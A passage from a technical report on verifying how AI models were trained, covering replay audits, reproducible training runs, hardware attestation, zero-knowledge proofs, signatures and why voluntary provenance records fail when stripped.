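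The rule about starting weights matters for derivative models. A proof for helper-7b would start from lab-7b, so the verifier would also need the laboratory's proof for lab-7b. Without this rule, anon-tuner could present the laboratory's work as its own.

The trainer can keep the data private until the verifier asks for particular segments, and the hashes prevent the trainer from substituting other data then. How much of the data the verifier sees depends on the number of passes the trainer makes over it. If the verifier replays a random 1% of each pass, it will see about 87% of the data over 200 passes. If there is only one pass, as is often the case for large language models, the verifier will see just 1%.

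### The chance of catching a forgery

Suppose the laboratory divides the training of lab-7b into 1,000 segments and a verifier replays 20 of them, chosen at random. This takes about 2% of the computing used for the original run. If the laboratory forged 50 segments, each replayed segment has about a 95% chance of being genuine. The chance that all 20 are genuine is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%, so the verifier has a 64% chance of catching the laboratory. Replaying 60 segments would raise this to about 95%.

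If the laboratory forged only one segment, the chance of catching it with 20 replays would be 2%. Sampling is therefore more likely to catch a laboratory that skipped much of the training or used a large undeclared dataset than one that made a small, targeted change. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

These odds also assume that the laboratory can't predict which segments the verifier will choose. Jia and colleagues' verifier replays the segments in which the weights changed most, rather than choosing at random. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer first publishes a hash that covers all the checkpoints from one pass through the data. The system then selects segments using a random value generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

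### The storage needed for a 7-billion-parameter model

Lab-7b's 7.6 billion weights take up 15.2 gigabytes, so saving them 1,000 times would take about 15 terabytes. To resume training exactly, the verifier also needs the state of the optimizer, the program that updates the weights. Common optimizers keep two running averages for each weight. At four bytes each, the precision Donaghy and colleagues used, these averages add 60.8 gigabytes. A full checkpoint is therefore 76 gigabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints take up 76 terabytes, 5,000 times the size of the released model.

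*SciCheck* reduces the total storage by letting the trainer delete the segments that weren't selected. A laboratory that went through its data only once would have to commit to its checkpoints more than once during that pass. If it committed after every 100 segments and kept two from each group, it would need less than 10 terabytes at any time. But nobody could later check the deleted segments, even if new evidence made one of them look suspicious.

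### Forged proofs and the choice of tolerance

Proof-of-learning turned out to be insecure. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) produced false proofs that passed verification and took less computing than honest training. Their team included all seven designers of the original scheme. Another group had already reported forgeries, but Fang and colleagues found these either impossible to reproduce or easy to block by changing the verifier's settings.

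One weakness was the tolerance, meaning how far the replayed weights could be from the saved ones. Suppose honest replays on various GPUs end up between 0.5% and 2% away. A 1% tolerance would reject some honest trainers, while a 3% tolerance would accept them all but also accept any false segment that ended up within 3%. Fang and colleagues argue that nobody can currently choose the best value, because there is no precise model of how hardware noise affects training.

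The distance is also a single number that summarizes differences in millions or billions of weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that several different checkpoints may therefore fall below the same threshold. Measurements of honest runs show how large accidental differences are, but they can't show what a forger could do while staying below that threshold.

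*SciCheck* still uses a tolerance, but it measures the error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, so it allows less error where the weights barely changed. Other researchers have looked for more evidence of what data the trainer used, or tried to remove the noise altogether.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In one of their methods, the trainer commits in advance to a random seed, the number from which software derives its random choices, so that the trainer cannot try many seeds and declare only the most convenient one.

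Another method relies on temporary overfitting. A model tends to do slightly better on data it has just seen, and the effect then fades. Suppose the laboratory's record lists a certain article in segment 400. If the checkpoint at the end of that segment does no better on the article than on similar texts, the laboratory may have trained on something else. The verifier can run this test without repeating the segment.

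Choi and colleagues report that their procedures caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. But the overfitting test must be run on a particular piece of data, so it is better suited to checking a declared document than to finding an undeclared one. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh add in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that the procedure works only for supervised learning and that models may not always overfit in this way.

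### Reproducing a run exactly

Srivastava and colleagues avoid using a tolerance by making the auditor's weights identical to the trainer's. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. The 64-bit results from different types of GPU differ only in the last digits, so rounding usually removes the difference. Rounding fails to do so when a result is almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers.

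For example, if one GPU calculates 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a rounding boundary. If the auditor gets 2.5001 and sees in the log that the trainer rounded down, the auditor rounds down too, and both continue with 2.

Because the weights now match exactly, the trainer and the auditor can compare hashes. The trainer combines the hashes of all its checkpoints into a Merkle tree and gives the auditor the root. The auditor repeats the training and builds its own tree. If the roots differ, a binary search finds the first segment with different results in about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge can then repeat just that segment to decide who is right. A trainer who refuses to share the necessary hashes fails the audit.

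The team tested the scheme on three types of NVIDIA GPU and reproduced the full training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 rounding decisions per step, but the trainer had to log others too because it couldn't know in advance which ones the auditor would need.

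For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per step. Srivastava and colleagues compare this with 2.78 gigabytes for proof-of-learning, about 140 times as much. But that figure applies only if the trainer saves the weights after every step. Saving them every 100 steps would take an average of about 28 megabytes per step, so most of the log's advantage would disappear.

The larger advantage is that the auditor can detect a single forged step, which checking only a sample of steps would probably miss. But the auditor has to repeat the whole run, so the scheme is meant for clients who already suspect something. It also needs at least one honest auditor with access to the data and the model. A dishonest trainer could falsify the rounding log, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would only let the trainer choose among models that the agreed data and settings could have produced. They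 left training across many GPUs, which large models require, for future work.

### Audits of larger models

Several 2026 systems continue this work. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee re-runs intervals of the training on its own hardware and keeps everything else the same. *ReplayAudit* (2026) deals with customers who pay someone else to fine-tune a model. It includes an audit of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which appears to be the largest model in a published replay audit.

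In that test, the trainer fine-tuned a LoRA adapter on a public set of instructions. Each checkpoint contained the adapter's weights, the states of the optimizer and random-number generators, and the position in the data. The verifier drew ten points at random only after the trainer had sealed the record. It reproduced the first seven, rejected the eighth and stopped there, after replaying 34 steps in total. A separate test showed that it would also have rejected one of the remaining points.

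The audit needed about 72 gigabytes of GPU memory, far more than an ordinary graphics card has, but the checkpoints were small because they left out the parent model's weights. Anon-tuner retrained all of helper-7b's weights, so each full checkpoint would again be about 76 gigabytes. TrainCo could save these checkpoints during the fine-tune and let an outside auditor re-run parts of the training from some of them, which would give the company evidence beyond TrainCo's signature.

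### Open-1B, a training run that anyone can replay

Developers of fully open models such as OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia publish the weights, the training data and the recipe. Someone who follows the recipe gets a similar model with different weights. The company Gensyn designed Open-1B, which Donaghy and colleagues released in September 2026, so that an auditor can reproduce every training step exactly. With 1.61 billion weights, it appears to be the largest language model whose full initial training outsiders can check in this way.

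Gensyn's software performs every addition in a fixed order, both within each GPU and between GPUs. It also derives the order of the data from the random seed alone, so changing the number of GPUs doesn't change that order. The rules apply to ordinary processors and Apple chips as well as NVIDIA GPUs. An auditor with one machine does the work of the 48 original GPUs in sequence, adds up the results in the same order and compares hashes.

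The training took 80,957 steps and used 400 billion tokens, the pieces of text that the model processes. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. At ten bytes per weight, these checkpoints add up to about 13 terabytes. After interruptions, Gensyn's engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint and used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps gave the same results as before.

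Training took 27.8 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, or about 32,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $96,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. The reproducible calculations took about five times as long as standard software, and almost seven times as long when every step was hashed. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, standard software could have processed the same text in about four days for roughly $14,000.

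The slow speed limited how much text Gensyn could train on. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on ten times as much text. To save time, Gensyn also did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text than a comparison model trained with 16-bit numbers.

Checking the whole run would take a single H100 more than two years, but checking a typical step would take about 15 minutes. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each. The researchers don't report how many steps outsiders have checked so far. A forged step would go undetected until someone replayed it. The volunteers also rely on a proprietary Gensyn library for the calculations, so their checks aren't fully independent of the company that trained the model.

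Even if volunteers checked every step, they would know which data went into the model, but not whether the data was harmless. Gensyn combined four public collections and relied mostly on their creators' filtering. If somebody had planted text in one of them, Open-1B could have learned from it and still passed the audit. Investigators could at least search the published data for the text, which the company in the running example can't do with the laboratory's private data.

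| Work | Largest model | Weights | Training that an auditor can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 23 million | Selected segments, within a tolerance |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2 | 117 million | A whole fine-tune, exactly |
| *ReplayAudit* | Qwen2.5-7B | About 7 billion, but only an adapter was trained | Randomly selected parts of a fine-tune |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Open-1B | 1.61 billion | Any step of the initial training, exactly |

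### Complete records without a replay

A developer can also publish a complete list of training data without making the run reproducible. *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026) includes Sourcelume, a project for recording where training data comes from. Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026) describe its two kinds of record in *Tiny model, full provenance*. One covers a dataset's origin, licence and previous holders. The other lists the datasets used to train a model, with the number of tokens from each and its share of the total.

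The model's developer writes the second record and marks its disclosure as "complete", "partial" or "undisclosed". This is clearer than SPDX's "NoAssertion", which can also mean that the author didn't know. Nierbeck and Goodyear tested the dataset records on a public Danish collection. The project's sample repository shows how to create a record for a small model.

Small models are the easiest to check, because their developers can list all the data and outsiders can afford to repeat the training. Sourcelume publishes claims in a standard form so that other people can compare and check them, but it doesn't certify that any record is true. Anon-tuner could mark its record for helper-7b "complete", but the company could test that claim by replay only if somebody still had helper-chats and the checkpoints from the fine-tune.

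## Proving a training run with secure hardware or cryptography

Two other methods produce evidence about a training run that people can check without repeating the training or seeing the data. In one, a chip signs a statement about the program it ran. In the other, the trainer computes a mathematical proof that the weights came from the declared program and data.

### How a chip measures and signs a run

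A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement about which code it is running. Neither the operating system nor the machine's owner should be able to read or change its memory. In Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues' *Laminator* (2024), the TEE is Intel's SGX, which calls its protected areas enclaves. If TrainCo had fine-tuned helper-7b in this way, the process would have been as follows:

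1. TrainCo loads the training program into an enclave, and the processor hashes the enclave's initial memory. This hash is the measurement. The memory includes a list of hashes for the software libraries that the program needs, so a change to any of them changes the measurement.
2. The program hashes lab-7b and helper-chats as it reads them, so nobody can swap a file between the hashing and the training.
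3. The program trains the model and hashes the final weights.
4. It places these hashes in a field of the enclave's report. The hardware adds the measurement and signs the report with a secret key that the machine's owner can't use. Intel calls the result a quote.
5. The company uses Intel's certificates to check that the key belongs to a genuine processor. It then compares the measurement with that of the program it expects, and the hash of the weights with its own files.

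The measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does, so a misleading training script would still get a valid quote. Somebody has to read the code first and publish the measurement of the version they approve. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out that attestation does nothing for security if the results go into a log that nobody reads. For the check to have any effect, the company would have to refuse to release a model that failed it.

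### AICert, Laminator and Atlas

Mithril Security's AICert uses a simpler device, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This is a security chip that records which software a computer has loaded but doesn't protect the software's memory while it runs. As the computer starts, it hashes each piece of software and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM combines each hash with the value already in one of its registers, so software that loads later can't erase an earlier entry. According to Mithril Security, AICert uses the last two registers for the training inputs and the final weights, and the TPM then signs the registers' contents.

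A user of AICert writes a configuration file for Axolotl, a program for fine-tuning language models. The file specifies the parent model, the dataset and the settings. AICert starts a virtual machine with a known operating system, runs the job and returns the model with an attestation report. Anon-tuner could have used AICert for helper-7b. Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable training of AI models*, which describes an early version of AICert, uses fine-tuning as a stand-in for full training.

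Mithril Security doesn't appear to have published an overhead figure for AICert. The TPM only stores and signs hashes, so hashing the files probably causes most of the delay. *AIBoMGen* describes AICert as providing strong evidence about the platform but only coarse evidence about what happens while the job runs.

Besides training, Laminator can attest to the make-up of a dataset, such as the share of women in it, and to a model's accuracy, fairness and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, using separate enclaves to measure them. Another enclave can attest that a model gave a particular output for a particular input.

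Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on an Intel server processor without a GPU. They trained VGG-11, an image classifier with 9.2 million weights, on 11,852 small photographs of faces. Ten passes through the data took 310 minutes, and Laminator's hashing and signing added 1.18 seconds, or about 0.01%. The highest overhead in the training tests was 0.32%, for a tiny model whose whole job took 11 seconds. These overheads are relative to training already running in an enclave, so they exclude the time the enclave itself adds and the much larger slowdown from training without a GPU.

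*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends attestation to a model's whole life, from preparing the data to running the finished model. It uses Intel's TDX, which protects an entire virtual machine. At each stage, Atlas signs a record of the inputs, the outputs and the process. The records form a chain of hashes like the one in Sharif's draft and go into an extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's log.

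Atlas increased training time by less than 8% in tests that the team calls preliminary. The team fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and versions of a search-ranking program based on two 2-billion-parameter models. The paper also cites earlier work in which models such as Llama 2 ran in SGX and TDX with less than 10% overhead.

### Trust in the chip

All TEE attestations depend on the chip maker. An attacker can sign a false statement about any training run if they extract a processor's signing key, or if the maker certifies a key that isn't in a real chip. Duddu and colleagues cite Foreshadow, a 2018 attack that extracted keys from SGX, and leave such problems to the platform's developer. *AIBoMGen* notes that both SGX and TDX have a history of side-channel flaws, which let attackers infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Mithril Security's *AICert tech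 overview* acknowledges that AICert also requires trust in the cloud provider, which supplies the machine.

Atlas's threat model excludes side-channel and physical attacks on the hardware. This matters most when a laboratory trains in its own data centre, because the party with a reason to lie has physical access to the machines. TrainCo's customers lack that access, so an attestation quote from TrainCo's hardware is good evidence that a customer such as anon-tuner has not lied about a training run, but weaker evidence that TrainCo has not.

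### Attested training on many GPUs

SGX and TDX protect ordinary processors, but developers train language models on GPUs. NVIDIA's H100 has its own TEE, and Duddu and colleagues planned to support it. Spoczynski and colleagues reported in 2025 that attestation for GPUs and similar chips was still hard to integrate, and they left training across several machines to future work. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes the company EQTY Lab's work with NVIDIA and Intel to build signed records of computations into their chips. Nobody appears to have published a test of attested training for a large language model across many machines.

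The main difficulty is that GPUs in a large run combine their results after every step, so each one influences all the weights. Suppose a trainer used 48 GPUs, as Gensyn did for Open-1B, and had valid quotes from 47 of them. The trainer could feed undeclared data to the last one without affecting the other quotes. Every machine would therefore have to verify the others before accepting their results, and the connections between them would need protection. Any machine added mid-run to replace a broken one would have to pass the same checks.

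Anon-tuner could fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a single machine with several GPUs, which avoids most of these problems. Attested training may therefore become practical for derivative models before it does for their base models.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For a proof of training, the trainer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights. A commitment, like a hash, fixes the data without disclosing them. The trainer then proves that the declared training algorithm, run on the committed dataset, produces the committed weights. The verifier doesn't need to see the data or trust a chip maker.

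The software that creates the proof turns the additions and multiplications of the training run into equations between polynomials, and the verifier tests these at random points. Suppose, for example, that a trainer falsely claims that (x + 1)(x + 2) equals x² + 4x + 2. The two sides agree only when x is 0, so almost any random point exposes the false claim. At x = 10, the left side is 132 and the right side is 142. Real proofs use much longer polynomials, but the verifier picks from so many possible points that a false claim has practically no chance of passing.

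Training is much harder to prove than the use of a finished model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives three reasons: training takes a long time, it involves random choices, and each step depends on the last. For every step, a proof has to cover the calculation of the model's predictions, the corrections to its weights and the optimizer's update.

The first systems proved the training of very simple models. Duddu and colleagues cite a 2023 system by Garg and colleagues for logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The system took 72 seconds to run and prove one training pass through 262,144 records with 1,024 attributes each. ZkAudit, another early system, lets auditors ask further questions about the committed data and weights after the trainer has proved the run. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a popular program that makes predictions with decision trees.

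Kaizen, from 2024, can prove the training of a neural network. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, which has roughly 10 million weights. The paper also cites a proof of privacy-protecting training that took about 100 hours on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images.

Lab-7b has about 760 times as many weights as VGG-11. If Kaizen's proving time grew in proportion, one step would take almost eight days to prove. A fine-tune of 1,000 steps would take about 22 years, and a run of 80,957 steps, the length of Open-1B's, would take about 1,750 years. These estimates are far too low, because a step in Kaizen's test used a small batch of images, while each step of Open-1B used nearly 5 million tokens.

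### Proving a result instead of the run

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step for a large language model. Their system, zkLLMPoT, instead proves how well the finished model does on a test. The auditor chooses the type of test, and the trainer commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after this commitment, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them. The trainer then runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights get the claimed score.

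The time needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. Proving the main operations of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters took between 41 and 59 seconds, and a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds. Checking the proof took less than half a second. These figures are for texts of 512 tokens and are sums of separate measurements for each type of operation.

zkLLMPoT's proof does not cover the training data, although the paper's full title calls it a proof of training. A model with a good score could have learned from any dataset. The method is also of limited use for released models such as helper-7b, because anyone with the weights can run the test directly. It is better suited to a laboratory that wants to support a claim about weights it keeps secret.

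### Proof of inference and FlashProve

Inference means running a finished model to produce an output. A proof of inference shows which model produced a particular output, but not how that model was trained. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system for creating such proofs. The provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Users could detect a service that had secretly switched to a cheaper model, or an attacker who had altered the response in transit.

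Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment took about 39 minutes to create and covers roughly 16 million requests. A single H100 could then prove about 110 tokens per second, or a 1,024-token request in about nine seconds. The proof was 18.78 megabytes, and a user's computer could check it in 17 to 21 seconds without a GPU.

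This is a large advance over VerInf, an earlier system. 智东西, in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), reports that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model and produced a 93.6-gigabyte proof, which took another 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a small desktop machine, so hardware explains part of the difference in speed.

FlashProve still needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Anthropic so far has no plans to use it in its own products, according to IT之家's *Anthropic正开发FlashProve开源系统* (2026). Errors in the software are another risk. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound, and wrote one of its two verifiers in Lean. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the code that people run all describe the same system.

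An auditor could use such proofs to confirm that a company is running the model the auditor tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a verification workshop, calls this technically feasible and commercially useful. In the running example, the company has its own copy of the quantized model, so it doesn't need a proof of inference. If it paid a hosting service to run helper-7b, it would need that proof and evidence that the service had committed to the published weights. Even with both, it wouldn't know whether the fault came from lab-7b or helper-chats.

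| System | Model | Statement that it proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression with 1,024 attributes | The training produced these weights | 72 seconds per pass, including training |
| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11, about 10 million weights | The training produced these weights | About 15 minutes per step |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | Up to 13 billion weights | The model gets this score | 131 seconds for the largest model's main operations |
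| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion in use | The model produced this output | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens |

FlashProve's speed gives a more hopeful estimate for proofs of training than Kaizen's does. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on it. If someone could prove training at a third of FlashProve's speed, a proof for a fine-tune on 10 million tokens would take about three days on one H100. A proof for an initial training run on 400 billion tokens, the amount used for Open-1B, would take about 3 million GPU-hours, or $9 million at $3 per hour.

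No system has reached that speed for training. FlashProve covers neither the optimizer nor the corrections to the weights. It also depends on committing to a model once and reusing that commitment for millions of requests, whereas training changes the weights at every step, so each step would need a new commitment. Other researchers have proved the fine-tuning of LoRA adapters, which is easier because most of the weights stay the same. For a full 7-billion-parameter run, secure hardware is much closer to practical use than cryptography.

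### A perfect proof about a mislabelled dataset

Suppose anon-tuner claims in the description of helper-chats that volunteers wrote all the conversations and agreed to their use in training, but actually copied them from a private support forum. TrainCo fine-tunes the model in a TEE, and the chip signs the correct hashes of lab-7b, helper-chats and helper-7b. If the description is in the dataset's folder, the signature also covers the false description.

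Everything in the attestation is true, and a zero-knowledge proof of the same run would be equally valid. Both cover the bytes used in training, and the same bytes produce the same weights whether or not their authors gave permission. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the data either, so a correct training run on conversations containing dangerous medical advice would still produce a valid proof.

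Mithril Security says AICert can be used to prove that a model was "not trained on copyrighted, biased or non-consensual PII data" (PII is personally identifiable information). But the company's technical overview correctly states that AICert certifies only that a specific piece of code ran on some data, and that users have to verify the content of both themselves.

A program inside a TEE can examine the data to some extent. For example, Laminator can attest the share of women in a census dataset, but it calculates this from the dataset's own entries for sex. If somebody had falsified those entries, the chip would sign a correctly calculated but false figure. A program could also compare each conversation with a list of texts the trainer has no right to use. It would find exact copies but miss anything that wasn't on the list.

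Duddu and colleagues therefore rely on outside parties to certify where data came from. A hospital could sign the hash of a set of patient records together with a statement that the patients had consented. The training attestation would contain the same hash, so anyone could link the hospital's statement to the finished model, and the hospital would be answerable if the statement were false. For helper-chats, only anon-tuner could make such a statement.

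The attestation could still help expose anon-tuner later. If the forum's owner found a copy of the helper-chats file, its hash would match the one in TrainCo's record, and the owner could show that anon-tuner had trained helper-7b on the stolen conversations.

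## Why voluntary records fail against people who remove them

Anon-tuner can upload helper-7b without TrainCo's attestation so that the forum's owner doesn't receive it. Republishing a model without its records, called stripping, works equally well against an AIBOM, a signature and a zero-knowledge proof.

The argument that voluntary records can't hold people like anon-tuner to account has four premises:

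1. The record is separate from the weights.
2. The model runs equally well without the record.
3. Removing the record costs the remover nothing and may benefit them.
4. Most honest models have no record either, so a missing record tells users little.

If all four are true, a record constrains only people who choose to comply with it, even if the cryptography has no weaknesses.

### Stripping, forging and copying

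Signatures do stop two other kinds of abuse: forging, which means creating a record that appears to come from somebody else, and copying, which means attaching a genuine record to a different model.

| Act | Example | Result of the company's check |
|---|---|---|
| Forging | Anon-tuner signs helper-7b in the laboratory's name | Fails, unless anon-tuner has stolen the laboratory's key or login |
| Copying | Anon-tuner puts the laboratory's model.sig next to helper-7b | Fails, because the weights have different hashes |
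| Lying under one's own name | Anon-tuner signs an AIBOM that names the wrong parent | Succeeds |
| Stripping | Anon-tuner uploads helper-7b with no records | There is nothing to check |

Copying can still succeed with an AIBOM that is unsigned or lacks a hash of the weights.

The icon that marks a file as signed is easier to fake than the signature itself. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that someone can paste the icon for signed images onto an unsigned one. Anon-tuner could put a picture of a "Signed" badge in its model card, which would fool users who looked for the badge instead of verifying the signature.

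### Records inside the file, in a log or in the weights

Most records for models are separate files. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* notes that a signed record can go inside an image or video file, but not inside existing dataset file formats.

Storing a record in the same file as the weights gives it little protection if one setting can delete it. Liu and Tsai examined one file from each of 198 popular repositories of quantized GGUF models. In 62 of the files, the header had notes about the calibration data, which the quantizer uses to decide which weights need the most accuracy. But llama.cpp's quantization program has an option, "hide-imatrix", that removes these notes.

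A public log is harder to defeat. If TrainCo logged its attestation, anon-tuner couldn't delete the entry, and anyone with helper-7b could hash the weights and search the log for a match. However, anon-tuner could change a single weight slightly before uploading the model, which would then behave the same but no longer match the logged hash.

A developer can also put a mark in the weights. For example, the laboratory could use a secret key to choose 256 weights and train lab-7b so that their plus and minus signs form a secret pattern. An unrelated model would match about 128 of the signs by chance, so a model that matched 200 would almost certainly descend from lab-7b. Light fine-tuning would leave most of the signs unchanged. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) describes watermarks on AI-generated content as functionally opposite to signatures, because a signature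 should break when someone alters the content, while a watermark should survive.

A mark can hold very little information, but it could identify the model and so lead investigators to an AIBOM on the laboratory's website. It is therefore an exception to the first premise, although its value depends on how well marks and other fingerprints survive deliberate attempts to remove them. The mark in lab-7b also identifies only the laboratory, because Anon-tuner has no reason to add its own. The company could not learn from it who made helper-7b or what was in helper-chats.

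### Software that refuses unsigned models

Developers can't simply delete all identifying information from a model, because the software needs some of it to run the model. On March 17, 2026, the Japanese technology company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 and called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model (Rakuten, 2026). Less than a day later, according to the Taiwanese site KOCPC, people noticed from a line of configuration code that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model. The suggested citation on Rakuten's model card names only Rakuten as the author.

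A configuration file describes a model's design but doesn't record where its weights came from. Someone could train new weights for DeepSeek's design, or hide a model's connection to DeepSeek by renaming the design and supplying loading code that uses the new name.

Users can also choose software that refuses to load a model without a valid signature. The software needs a list of accepted signers, because anon-tuner could open a new account and sign anything. If the company in the running example had used such a list, it probably would not have shipped the second account's file.

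This protects the company but doesn't bind anon-tuner. Other people can keep using llama.cpp, and because it is open source, anyone can remove a check from it. The company would also have to do without almost every model on Hugging Face, including those from honest publishers.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Encryption can make a record necessary for running a model. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside trusted execution environments, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for laboratories that let customers run confidential models on their own servers. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by an OPAQUE executive, explains how it works:

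1. The laboratory encrypts the weights. Together with the organization that will hold the decryption key, it signs a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the approved software and hardware.
2. The customer's server asks the key service for a challenge, a value that it can use only once.
3. The server's processor signs a statement that covers the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary public key. The manifest can require similar evidence from the GPU.
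4. The key service compares the statement with the manifest. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key, so that only this server can read it.
5. The server has to renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the server must stop running the model and erase the key.

NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* describes a similar design, in which the server gets the key only if all the evidence matches. Under either system, a customer who deleted the manifest or the attestation would be left with an unreadable file.

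WCM is still a developer preview. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration runs as an ordinary program with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the logic of the protocol but skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Like other attestation systems, WCM fails if an attacker extracts a chip's signing key. It also doesn't stop approved software from exporting the weights if that software has a function for doing so.

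WCM can't restrict the use of weights that a laboratory has already published unencrypted. Anyone with a readable copy of lab-7b can run it without contacting a key service, and those copies would still work if the laboratory later released an encrypted version.

If the laboratory had used WCM from the start, anon-tuner could have fine-tuned lab-7b only with approved software on approved hardware. But then lab-7b would not have been a model that anyone could download and alter. WCM therefore prevents stripping only if the developer gives up open release, and it would stop protecting a model as soon as one readable copy leaked.

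### Licences and reputations

Removing a record can have legal consequences if the record includes the notices that licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require. OpenMDW, a newer licence for models, has a similar requirement, according to PyTorch's *The open source legacy and AI's licensing challenge*. Jewitt and colleagues point to cases in which courts treated the conditions of open-source licences as enforceable.

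These conditions cover notices but not AIBOMs or attestations, so anon-tuner could probably comply by keeping the laboratory's licence and notices and deleting everything else. If anon-tuner deleted those too, the laboratory would have to identify it before suing. Often there is no notice to keep. In the audit by Jewitt and colleagues, only 1.5% of permissively labelled models and datasets from major organizations on Hugging Face had both the licence text and a notice.

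Reputation can be a stronger incentive to disclose a parent model. Modifiers who credit a well-known one may attract more users, and companies that hide one risk embarrassment. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from China. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that this came out only after Kimi employees investigated Composer 2, and that Cursor drew criticism for it. Kimi's developers congratulated Cursor and described its use of their model as part of "an authorized commercial partnership", in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The omission therefore hurt Cursor's reputation but, as far as is known, had no legal consequences.

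Cursor and Rakuten had a reason to present their models as their own work, and critics knew whom to blame. Anon-tuner has a stronger reason to hide its sources, because the conversations in helper-chats are stolen. It can also abandon its account if anyone complains. The third premise is therefore weak for well-known companies but holds for most anonymous accounts.

### How much a missing signature tells a user

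Suppose a hub has 10,000 models, of which 100, or 1%, are bad, and nobody ever signs a bad model. If publishers sign 2% of the 9,900 honest models, 9,702 honest models and all 100 bad ones are unsigned. The chance that an unsigned model is bad is then 100 in 9,802, or 1.02%. In general, if b is the share of bad models and s is the share of honest models with signatures:

chance that an unsigned model is bad = b ÷ (b + (1 − b) × (1 − s))

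| Honest models signed | Honest models unsigned | Bad models unsigned | Chance that an unsigned model is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,900 | 100 | 1.00% |
| 2% | 9,702 | 100 | 1.02% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 100 | 1.98% |
| 95% | 495 | 100 | 16.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 100 | 50.3% |

The chance that an unsigned model is bad rises steeply only when nearly all honest publishers sign. When half of them do, an unsigned model is still only about twice as likely to be bad as one picked at random.

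*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%.

One of the table's two favourable assumptions is that bad publishers never sign. If half of them signed from new accounts, the 16.8% figure would fall to 9.2%, and 50 bad models would have valid signatures.

The other assumption is that honest publishers' signatures are always valid. On Maven Central, where nearly all files had signatures in 2023, Schorlemmer and colleagues found that only 72.9% of the signatures were valid. If honest publishers' models had the same rates of signing and validity, about 71% of them would pass a check. A model without a valid signature would then have only a 3.3% chance of being bad.

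### Content Credentials on images

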